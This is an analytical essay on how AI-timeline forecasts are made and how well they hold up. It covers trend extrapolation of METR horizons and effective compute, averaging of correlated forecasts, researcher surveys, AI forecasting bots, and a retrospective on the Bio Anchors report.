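Even forecasters with very short timelines have compromised in this way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell to 4.5. A four-month doubling time is almost exactly halfway between METR's slowest and fastest trends, counted in doublings. Partly because of these changes, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its software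 engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Forecasters also need a target to turn the growth rate into a date. In the same update, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the need for a target one of the method's "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies.

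### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it relies less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and it estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the scores. Harder benchmarks can therefore be used to track progress once models have nearly solved the easier ones.

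This index also sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two more years at that rate would add 28 points, while multiplying the growth rate by 0.9 each quarter would reduce the gain to 18. The index shows no sign of slowing so far. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record by five points, which would take more than four months at the average rate.

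Progress at Anthropic has been especially fast. METR estimates that the company's gains on the index have come about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anyone who damped Anthropic's trend in October 2025 would have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

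Unlike hours of human work, though, points on the index have no natural meaning, so nobody can say whether going from 160 to 174 is as large an improvement as going from 146 to 160. The index could keep rising in a straight line even as gains in models' usefulness slow. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of employees.

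### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is the best-known forecast that extends a trend without damping it. The trend is in effective compute, and the argument has four steps:

1. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI's models went from roughly the ability of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4).
2. The computation used to train leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over three times, and better algorithms add about as much again. Effective compute therefore grows about tenfold a year.
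3. If this continues, models at the end of 2027 will have about 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute, an increase comparable to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They will also gain from "unhobbling", such as tools and time to reason, which turns a chatbot into an agent.
4. Another jump in ability of the same size would produce models that can do the work of an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

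Even mild damping would delay the date. If growth in effective compute shrank by 10% each year from 2023, developers would reach the 100,000-fold increase in about 2030 instead of at the end of 2027.

Aschenbrenner's forecast for effective compute has been about right. Nathan Delisle audited the numbers in June 2025 and found the predicted pace roughly supported, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. A scorecard from mid-2026, two years after publication, rated three of eight predictions as on track, including this one. It left two open, including AGI by 2027, and listed two as too early to grade.

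Aschenbrenner's clearest success on the scorecard was his prediction about investment, which grew even faster than he expected. His one clear failure was predicting that openly available models would fall behind. The best Chinese ones were only about three to six months behind the leading American models. This matters for his argument that America could keep a lasting lead by guarding its algorithms and models, but it has little bearing on when AGI will arrive.

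Revenue is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner sketched an annual rate of about $100 billion by roughly mid-2026. In a March 2026 evaluation, Jamie Harris put the most generous figure at about $60 billion and counted this against the essay. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined rate passed $100 billion in July, so the sketch now looks nearly right for the leading companies together. It is still too high for any single company, since Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion in September.

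These results support the second step and, so far, the third, but provide much less evidence for the fourth. The scorecard also counted as on track the prediction that models would outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026. That rating relied mostly on benchmark scores, and Epoch AI's test on its own work gives reason to doubt it. Harris noted that AI had reached the expected benchmark levels without the shocking leap that Aschenbrenner described. Aschenbrenner's decision not to damp the growth in his computing forecast was a good one over these two years, but extrapolating computing cannot establish whether that growth will produce an AI researcher.

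### The case for a slowdown

Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the trend to last. He projects that by about 2030 a single training cluster would cost more than $1 trillion and use over 20% of America's current electricity production. A cluster ten times larger would cost $10 trillion and need twice the country's current production. Cheaper and more efficient chips would help, but not enough to sustain the trend. He therefore argues that AI will either reach AGI around the end of this decade or improve much more slowly afterward.

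This is the strongest reason to expect a slowdown, because it rests on simple arithmetic about a known cause. Armstrong and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence before anyone abandons a long trend. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expect growth in training computation and in the human research workforce to slow, leaving aside any help from AI.

Some recent gains may also be hard to repeat. AI companies have greatly increased the computation they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They could increase it much faster than their total computation when it was a small part of that total, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the total. Data may become a limit too. Companies have already used much of the good text on the internet, and reinforcement learning works best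 where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

AI may already be improving more slowly at work that is harder to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was about 27 hours, while the figures for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's figure had grown far more slowly since June than the forecasts implied.

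The gap is probably smaller than it looks. METR hasn't measured a 27-hour horizon at 80% success, and in October Todd thought the horizon was on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. Six hours would be about 30 times OpenAI's figure, rather than 133 times. Comparing the same models, Naam also gets ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Anthropic may also be ahead, but it hasn't published similar data.

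AI's horizon could be much shorter on messy work than on tidy tasks without progress slowing. If the horizon on messy work were always one-thirtieth of the horizon on tidy tasks, both would double at the same rate. Naam's finding about growth is more important, but it covers only June to October.

METR's newer tests fit this mixed picture. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test where models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. But within a year, newer models' designs went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", so AI is still improving at this kind of work, though from a lower starting point.

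Forecasters who argue that growth must eventually stop still have to say when. In February 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's curve was an S-curve about to level off. According to FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic released models the same day that kept the trend going. METR explains that this mistake is easy to make because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Forecasters can't tell from the curve when growth will slow, so they need evidence about the causes of growth, such as budgets, chip production and electricity.

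### How would we know it had started?

Test scores alone could understate or overstate progress. When models have solved nearly all the tasks in a test, scores stop rising even if the models keep improving. When only a few hard tasks remain, one or two lucky results can make a model's horizon look much longer than it is.

The most convincing sign of a slowdown would be a longer doubling time across several leading models in a row, on new tasks that people have completed and timed. If the doubling time went back from four months to seven, the horizon after six months would be shorter than the fast trend predicts by a factor of about 1.6. In January 2026, the upper end of METR's interval for the best model was 2.3 times its central estimate, so a difference of 1.6 could easily be noise. After a year the factor would be 2.4, and after 18 months 3.8. Comparing models on the same tasks removes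 some of the noise, but forecasters would probably still need about a year to be confident.

Cuts in spending plans would give an earlier warning than benchmark results, because companies order chips and arrange electricity well before they train a model. A forecaster who sees such cuts should start damping the trend immediately. Until then, it makes sense to use a recent trend for the next year or two, with a wide range around it, and to lower the growth from computation in forecasts beyond about 2030.

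## Does combining forecasts help when the forecasters may share an error?

Someone who can't tell which AI forecast is best can average several. Combining forecasts is among the most heavily tested advice in the Golden Rule checklist, and it rarely does harm. But averaging only removes errors that the forecasters don't share. AI forecasters mostly watch the same models, benchmarks and reports, so thousands of them can be wrong in the same direction.

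### Why averaging works

Suppose one forecaster expects a milestone in 2030, another expects it in 2040, and it happens in 2034. They miss by four years and six years, but their average, 2035, misses by only one. One forecast is too early and the other too late, so their errors mostly cancel.

Averaging forecasts doesn't cancel their errors when they are all too high or all too low. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The average of the two forecasts, $4.00, was $3.50 too low, the same as the average of the two groups' errors. Averaging can't do worse than the average of the individual errors, so it is a safe default, but here it was no better than picking one group at random.

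A correlation, r, measures how much forecasters' errors overlap. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose n equally good forecasters have errors with variance s², and each pair of errors has correlation r. To get the variance of the average's error, we add up n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then divide by n². This simplifies to:

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

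Suppose each forecaster's error has a shared part and a personal part, and the shared part makes up a fraction r of the variance. Averaging more forecasters shrinks the personal part's contribution to the variance, (1 − r)/n for n forecasters, toward zero but doesn't change the shared part.

The table shows the typical error of the average as a percentage of a single forecaster's.

| Number of forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
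|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 61% | 80% |
| 100 | 10% | 55% | 78% |
| 2,778 | 2% | 55% | 77% |

If forecasters' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging 100 forecasts cuts the error to a tenth of a single forecaster's. If r is 0.6, averaging cuts it only to 78%, which is worse than two independent forecasters would manage, and adding thousands more people would barely help. The formula also assumes that forecasters have no consistent bias. If they always expect AI too late, that bias adds to the error, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

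### How much combining has helped

Armstrong and colleagues cite seven studies that combined the forecasts of between 4 and 79 experts. The average forecast had 12% less error than the typical expert's. A study of three American presidential elections, with 12 to 15 experts each, found the same reduction. By the formula, a 12% reduction with about a dozen experts means that r is about 0.75. The estimate is rough because it treats the study's measure of error as a standard deviation, but it suggests that experts share most of their error.

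Combining different extrapolation methods reduced error by 16% on average in five studies, and combining different kinds of method reduced it by 11.5% in 11 studies. The error reductions from combining causal models ranged from 3.4% for forecasts of national output to 39% for ten-year population forecasts.

The largest gain came from averaging four ways of forecasting American presidential elections: polls, prediction markets, expert judgment and statistical models. The combined forecast had 47% less error than the typical method. By the same rough calculation, the four methods' errors were almost uncorrelated. The result is impressive, but it rests on six elections, and Armstrong and Graefe were among the researchers. Combining the methods probably worked well because they used different data, while a dozen election experts mostly read the same polls.

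Armstrong and colleagues recommend combining forecasts from 8 to 12 experts who know different things and are likely to have different biases. They also recommend weighting the forecasts equally unless there is strong evidence that some are much better. A 1989 review of over 200 papers found that simple averages were usually the most accurate.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Its confidence interval was narrower than the 2022 survey's, which the paper attributes to the larger sample rather than to greater agreement among researchers. A large sample gives a precise estimate of what the average researcher thinks, which may still be far from the truth. If AI researchers' errors overlap as much as the election experts' did, the average of all 2,778 forecasts has only about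 13% less error than a typical researcher's forecast.

For example, about 250 researchers estimated how long AI would take to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their pooled forecast was 27 years, but it took three. Asking ten times as many researchers would have produced much the same forecast.

The wording of a question can also cause a shared error, because it influences everyone who reads it. Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of happening, and asked the other half for the chance that it would happen by a given year. For machines that outperform people at every task, the median forecast was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. They don't know which wording is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which led to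 the date of 2047. Armstrong and colleagues recommend this procedure, but they found no studies of whether it improves accuracy.

The gap between the forecasts for every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) is much larger. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of people. It exceeded 60 years in all three of their surveys (2016, 2022 and 2023).

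They don't know the cause, but the questions differed in two other ways. Before answering about all occupations, researchers estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific difficult jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Only the tasks question asked researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

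Averaging 2047 and 2116 gives about 2081, but there is no reason to think the true date lies between them. If machines can do every task by 2035, the dates from both wordings were much too late.

Wording effects can be even larger for unlikely events. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), respondents in a 2023 survey gave human extinction by 2100 a median chance of 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other events' probabilities, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

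The survey's date also depends on how analysts process the answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each researcher's three pairs and average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment. Averaging the curves can produce a probability that nobody holds. If one researcher in ten were certain that AGI would arrive by 2027 and the others were certain it would come later, the pooled forecast would be a 10% chance by 2027.

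A survey's result also depends on who answers. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia put the date when machines would outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other researchers did, so a survey with more of them would have found an earlier date.

Wording is also a problem in the newest survey, from spring 2026, in which the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. The main text of the institute's post compares AGI with a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote mentions "top human performance", a higher standard.

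### Agreement between methods

Researcher surveys, Metaculus and computation-based models have all moved toward earlier AGI dates. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues describe these methods as independent and argue that the agreement "strengthens the signal", though they warn that all the methods have significant limitations.

The methods are less independent than this suggests. Metaculus forecasters can read the surveys and the models, and all three groups saw ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2022, surveyed researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years closer, to 2047, in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Those releases may have been excellent evidence that AGI was closer, but they are still the same evidence when several groups react to them.

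The agreement is still some evidence, because a coding mistake in a forecasting model or a confusing survey question would affect only one method and so can't explain why all the forecasts moved. But agreement can't rule out a mistake that everyone makes, such as assuming an AI model that does well on tests will do well at a job.

If the new dates are closer to the truth, the dates from all these methods were much too late a few years ago, so the methods have shared a large error before. They also agree only on the direction of the shift, not on the dates themselves. Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates of prediction markets and computation-based models in the 2030s, compared with 2047 for the researcher survey.

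### Three methods from one team

The AI Futures Project combines methods within a single forecast. It used to estimate when an automated coder would arrive from METR's time horizon alone. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two more measures, so the model now has three "anchors":

- Time horizon: how long a task AI can complete, compared with the length that would correspond to an automated coder.
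- Uplift: how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.
- Revenue: how much the leading AI company earns, compared with what it would earn once it had an automated coder.

Each author chooses inputs for the three anchors and weights each one. The model then mixes the three forecasts. The authors give uplift the most weight because they are less uncertain about how much uplift an automated coder would provide.

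In simplified form, the uplift method extrapolates how much AI speeds up engineers. If AI makes them twice as fast, uplift is 2 and the gain from AI (uplift minus one) is 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an automated coder is about May 2028.

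Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave "basically the same answer, independently", which made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they would produce. The anchors also draw on different sources: timed tasks, engineers' experience and customers' payments. If engineers exaggerate how much AI helps them, that error won't affect the revenue figures.

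The same person chose the inputs for all three anchors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The inputs are also very uncertain. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4, and Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate from the employee surveys that the gain doubles every 3.5 months. With those numbers, the simple uplift method gives mid-2027. With Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time and an uplift of 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value, it gives early 2030. Someone who already expects an automated coder in 2028 may find the inputs that lead to that date the most reasonable, even without doing the arithmetic. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased in this way, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift method before choosing his uplift inputs.

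All three anchors also use the same projection of how fast effective compute will grow. If that projection is too high or too low, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

Brendan Halstead, the third author, responded to the mixture by becoming less confident. Halstead lowered the chance of an automated coder from the 70% given by Halstead's version of the model to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. This seems wiser than Kokotajlo's response, since a mixture of three anchors can't include the ways all three might fail.

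The forecasts soon moved considerably earlier. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029, and the other authors expected it later. After METR's November estimate of Anthropic's progress, Lifland and colleagues called the amount of acceleration due to AI "very unexpected", and all of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By their own later judgment, the dates they forecast in August were too late, and the agreement between the anchors had not revealed this error.

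Other people revised their forecasts because of the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes revisions by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, among others. If Anthropic's true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, many of these people will have overreacted for the same reason. Anyone who treats their revisions as separate evidence counts METR's estimate several times.

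### Does forecasting skill carry over to AI?

If a crowd of AI researchers shares an error, people with a record of accurate forecasts might avoid it. But the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel earned their record on geopolitical questions, according to Murphy and colleagues.

Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives several reasons why that skill may not carry over, including the lack of feedback on long-range questions and the possibility that forecasters learn habits that only work over short periods. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for the next three months but may be bad for the next ten years.

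Forecasting tournaments reward forecasters who lean toward "nothing happens". In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* tournament covering early 2026, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". A forecaster with this habit will build a good record on such questions until a major change comes.

Good forecasters also disagree about AI. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group that expects AI to bring relatively large changes, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected smaller ones. A combined forecast therefore depends partly on which successful forecasters the organiser chooses to ask.

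Still, superforecasters were the most accurate group in forecasting the trial of AI help for laboratory novices, where the other groups were too optimistic about AI. Their record is a reason to consult them, but not to assume that their AGI dates are as accurate as their election forecasts.

### AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are top human forecasters, on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The comparison relies on extrapolation because the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The best system, from a company called Cassi, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information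 and combines forecasts from several models.

Direct contests had similar results. In early 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by 1.25 points per question, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI came third, behind two humans, in the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about 50 questions.

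Some of this success may come from copying market prices. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction platforms, and the forecasters can see the current market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the concern is reasonable. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether any of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters beat the market price. After allowing for the number of tests, none did, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. An AI that mostly repeats the market price can score well, but it adds little to an average that already includes the market.

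*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls the field of AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best forecasters, both human and AI, have expected too little progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of the year, and OpenAI published a solution in September. Some experts told Alexander that there was no real problem, and one surprise is weak evidence. But the error was in the same direction as the earlier ones, so adding AI forecasters to a human panel would not have corrected it.

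The bots' instructions may be part of the reason. Metaculus runs 65 bots, all with the same prompt, which includes a reminder to favour the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This advice is sensible for most of the tournament's questions, but it could produce a shared error about AI. The bots built by other people also have a lot in common. In a survey of their builders, the ten top-ranked respondents all reported using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model.

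Metaculus found that teams of bots stopped improving at about ten members and got worse after that. The formula for averaging assumes equally good forecasters, but Metaculus added bots in order of rank, starting with the best. Adding a less accurate forecaster who makes similar mistakes can make the average worse.

Alexander also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. This matters because many AI timelines are conditional. The AI Futures Project's dates, for example, now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

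### What would real diversity require?

Combining the four election methods worked well partly because they all forecast the same thing. AI forecasters would have to agree on a milestone before combining their forecasts, since it makes no sense to average Metaculus's date for AGI with the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder.

They would also need people who are likely to be wrong for different reasons. Sarma and colleagues suggest bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex systems researchers. An economist who starts from company accounts and a computer scientist who starts from benchmarks could both be badly wrong, but they probably wouldn't make the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues would rather have experts explain exactly where they disagree than reach a consensus.

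Forecasters should write down their forecasts before seeing anyone else's. The *Delphi* method does this with a panel of experts, who give anonymous forecasts and reasons, read a summary of the group's answers, and then revise. Armstrong and colleagues cite eight studies that compared Delphi with ordinary meetings. Delphi was more accurate in five and less accurate in one, and there was no difference in two.

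Well-known AI forecasters read one another's posts and adjust their numbers in public. Kokotajlo, for example, chose a longer doubling time for uplift partly because he respects the judgment of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. This probably makes each person's forecast more accurate, but it makes their average less useful because their errors become more alike. The AI Futures Project could test its three anchors properly by having a different person set the inputs for each one without seeing the other results.

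Researchers could also measure how much forecasters' errors overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute has hundreds of people's forecasts on the same questions, so it could calculate the correlation between their errors as the questions resolve. One bot builder, Jan Flatley-Feldman, has already used correlation to choose models. He included xAI's Grok in a group of models because its forecasts had a low correlation with the others', and the bot finished 11th out of 173.

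Until someone has measured how much the errors in AGI forecasts overlap, it makes sense to average within each group of forecasters first and then across groups. Otherwise, a survey of 2,778 researchers would far outweigh a panel of a dozen economists, even if the researchers all made the same mistake.

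## Did breaking the problem into parts help the Bio Anchors forecast?

Decomposition means splitting a question into parts, estimating each one and combining the estimates. Ajeya Cotra did this in Bio Anchors (2020), and most of the parts have held up well. But Cotra badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, and that error alone probably moved the forecast date more than ten years later.

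### What the experiments found

Decomposition reduced error by an average of 35% in the nine papers for which Armstrong and colleagues had an effect size. The tests most like Bio Anchors are three experiments by Donald MacGregor, in which people estimated quantities they were very unsure about, such as how many pieces of mail the US Postal Service had handled in the past year. MacGregor had them estimate the components, averaged the answers for each component and multiplied the averages. This reduced the typical error by 36%, 50% and 67% compared with direct estimates.

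In other studies, forecasters added the parts together. Seven teams of experts predicted project lengths with 49% less error when they forecast each part separately. Researchers forecast passenger numbers at each of 179 American airports and added them up, and the total had about half the error of a single national forecast.

These forecasters knew something useful about each part. Someone who has no idea how much mail a country sends may still know roughly how many households it has. Armstrong and colleagues expect decomposition to help most when the whole is very uncertain and breaking it into parts lets forecasters use more of what they know. They also warn that forecasters have too little knowledge or data about some problems for decomposition to work.

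Breaking a forecast into parts helps only if the parts are much easier to estimate than the whole. Suppose a forecast multiplies four parts, and the forecaster is typically off by a factor of two on each. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel, and the product will typically be off by a factor of about four. That is better than a direct guess that is off by a factor of ten, but worse than one off by a factor of three. If all four errors are in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 16.

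### How Bio Anchors worked

The foundation Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, as Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra split the problem into four parts:

- how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020's algorithms
- how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount
- how fast computation would get cheaper
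- how much a developer would be willing to spend

Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. For the first part, Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has no single obvious answer, so Cotra used six, called the biological anchors. The medians and weights in the table come from Epoch AI's guide to the report. The last column shows how far Cotra thought better algorithms could reduce each amount by 2100.

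| Anchor | What it represents | Median FLOP | Weight | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | 100-fold |
| Genome | A brain-sized network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 1,000-fold |
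| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | All computation by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six anchors were much too low.

"Horizon" here means roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a company might have to wait months. For the three horizon anchors, the calculation was:

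training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

The other three parts extended trends. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

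Together, these assumptions gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Cotra considered a median as early as 2040 or as late as 2090 defensible.

### Why the rates mattered so much

As a simplified example, not Cotra's actual calculation, suppose that the largest affordable training run in 2020 was too small by a factor of 10 billion, or ten orders of magnitude. Cotra's later rates work out to yearly gains of 0.10 to 0.15 orders of magnitude from better algorithms, 0.12 from lower prices and 0.15 from higher spending. At a total of 0.35 a year, slightly below their sum, the gap closes in about 29 years, in 2049. At 0.8 a year, it closes in 12.5 years, in 2032.

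An error in the size of the gap matters less, unless it is huge. If the gap is 11 orders of magnitude instead of 10, the forecast date is about three years later at the slower rate and just over one year later at the faster rate. Cotra made an error of about this size. By 2022 she had concluded that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed.

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review that the choice of horizon hardly mattered either, because the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out. That is true of the weighted average, but someone who trusted only the short or only the long horizon would have got a very different date, because the two are five orders of magnitude apart, which is about 14 years at the slower rate.

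### The error about algorithms

Alexander found that Bio Anchors was right about the main thing, that AI would keep improving as developers used more computation. Its forecasts of spending and prices were also close, so Cotra more or less predicted the boom in data centres.

Alexander's numbers come from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and of Davidson's later takeoff model with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. (Cotra's rates for later years multiply to only about 2.4-fold a year, probably because she expected spending to grow faster before 2025.) Both forecasters left out the growing length of training runs, but their main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. They expected efficiency to improve by 30% a year, and it improved by 200%. On a logarithmic scale, that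 gap accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall.

Cotra's estimate came mainly from one paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took 44 times less computation in 2019, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers had been able to work directly on image recognition but couldn't test improvements on a transformative model that didn't exist yet.

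That adjustment explains less than a third of the error. Without it, Cotra would have assumed an improvement of 68% a year, still far below 200%. The larger problem was the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Researchers had already made most of the easy improvements for matching an old image classifier, while the most advanced models had much more room to improve.

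The limits on algorithmic progress were also too low. Tripling every year for six years gives a 729-fold improvement, which is already nearly all of the 1,000-fold improvement that Cotra allowed the medium-horizon anchor for the whole century. Anyone correcting the rate in 2020 would have had to raise this limit too, so fixing the forecast was a little harder than Alexander suggests.

Cotra wrote in the report that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other part. When she released it, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she added that she had focused on the structure and that many inputs weren't well pinned down. Her disclosure let other people find the error but didn't prevent it. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong parts, which seems fair.

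With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging because it matches what many forecasters now expect. But AGI hasn't arrived, so the date can only be compared with current opinion, not with an outcome. Davidson's model also includes AI speeding up AI research, which Cotra's didn't. Still, the result suggests that wrong inputs, more than the structure, explain why the old dates were so much later than today's.

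### Cotra's revisions

By 2022 Cotra's median was 2040, the earliest estimate she had considered defensible two years before. She had decided that AI wouldn't need to automate all of science to be transformative, since automating most AI research would speed up everything else. AI research also seemed learnable with short horizons. Neither change directly corrected her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, though she now expected investment and automation to speed up research.

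In the comments on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), one reader asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, having heard that newer data suggested about one year. Another pointed out that the AlexNet paper had found 16 months. Assuming one year would still have been too slow, but much closer.

Cotra has since moved to much earlier dates. In March 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year, meaning an AI company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by only 25%. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra expects AI that can sustain itself without people "more likely than not within 10 years". Both milestones differ from the one in Bio Anchors, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

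### How the critics have fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected AGI much sooner, rejected the whole method. He thought the brain's computation was a poor guide to how much an AI would need, and that researchers would probably discover a new approach that made the calculation irrelevant. Alexander paraphrases him as predicting that, two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away.

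The new approach Yudkowsky had in mind hasn't appeared so far. Reasoning models, which use more computation while answering, sped up progress from 2024, but Alexander doesn't consider them that kind of break. Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates has held up better. He reasoned that if scaling would take until the 2050s, researchers had decades to find something faster, so AGI would come early either because scaling worked quickly or because something replaced it. Scaling working quickly now looks more likely. Yudkowsky was probably right that Cotra's forecast was too late, but his explanation was wrong.

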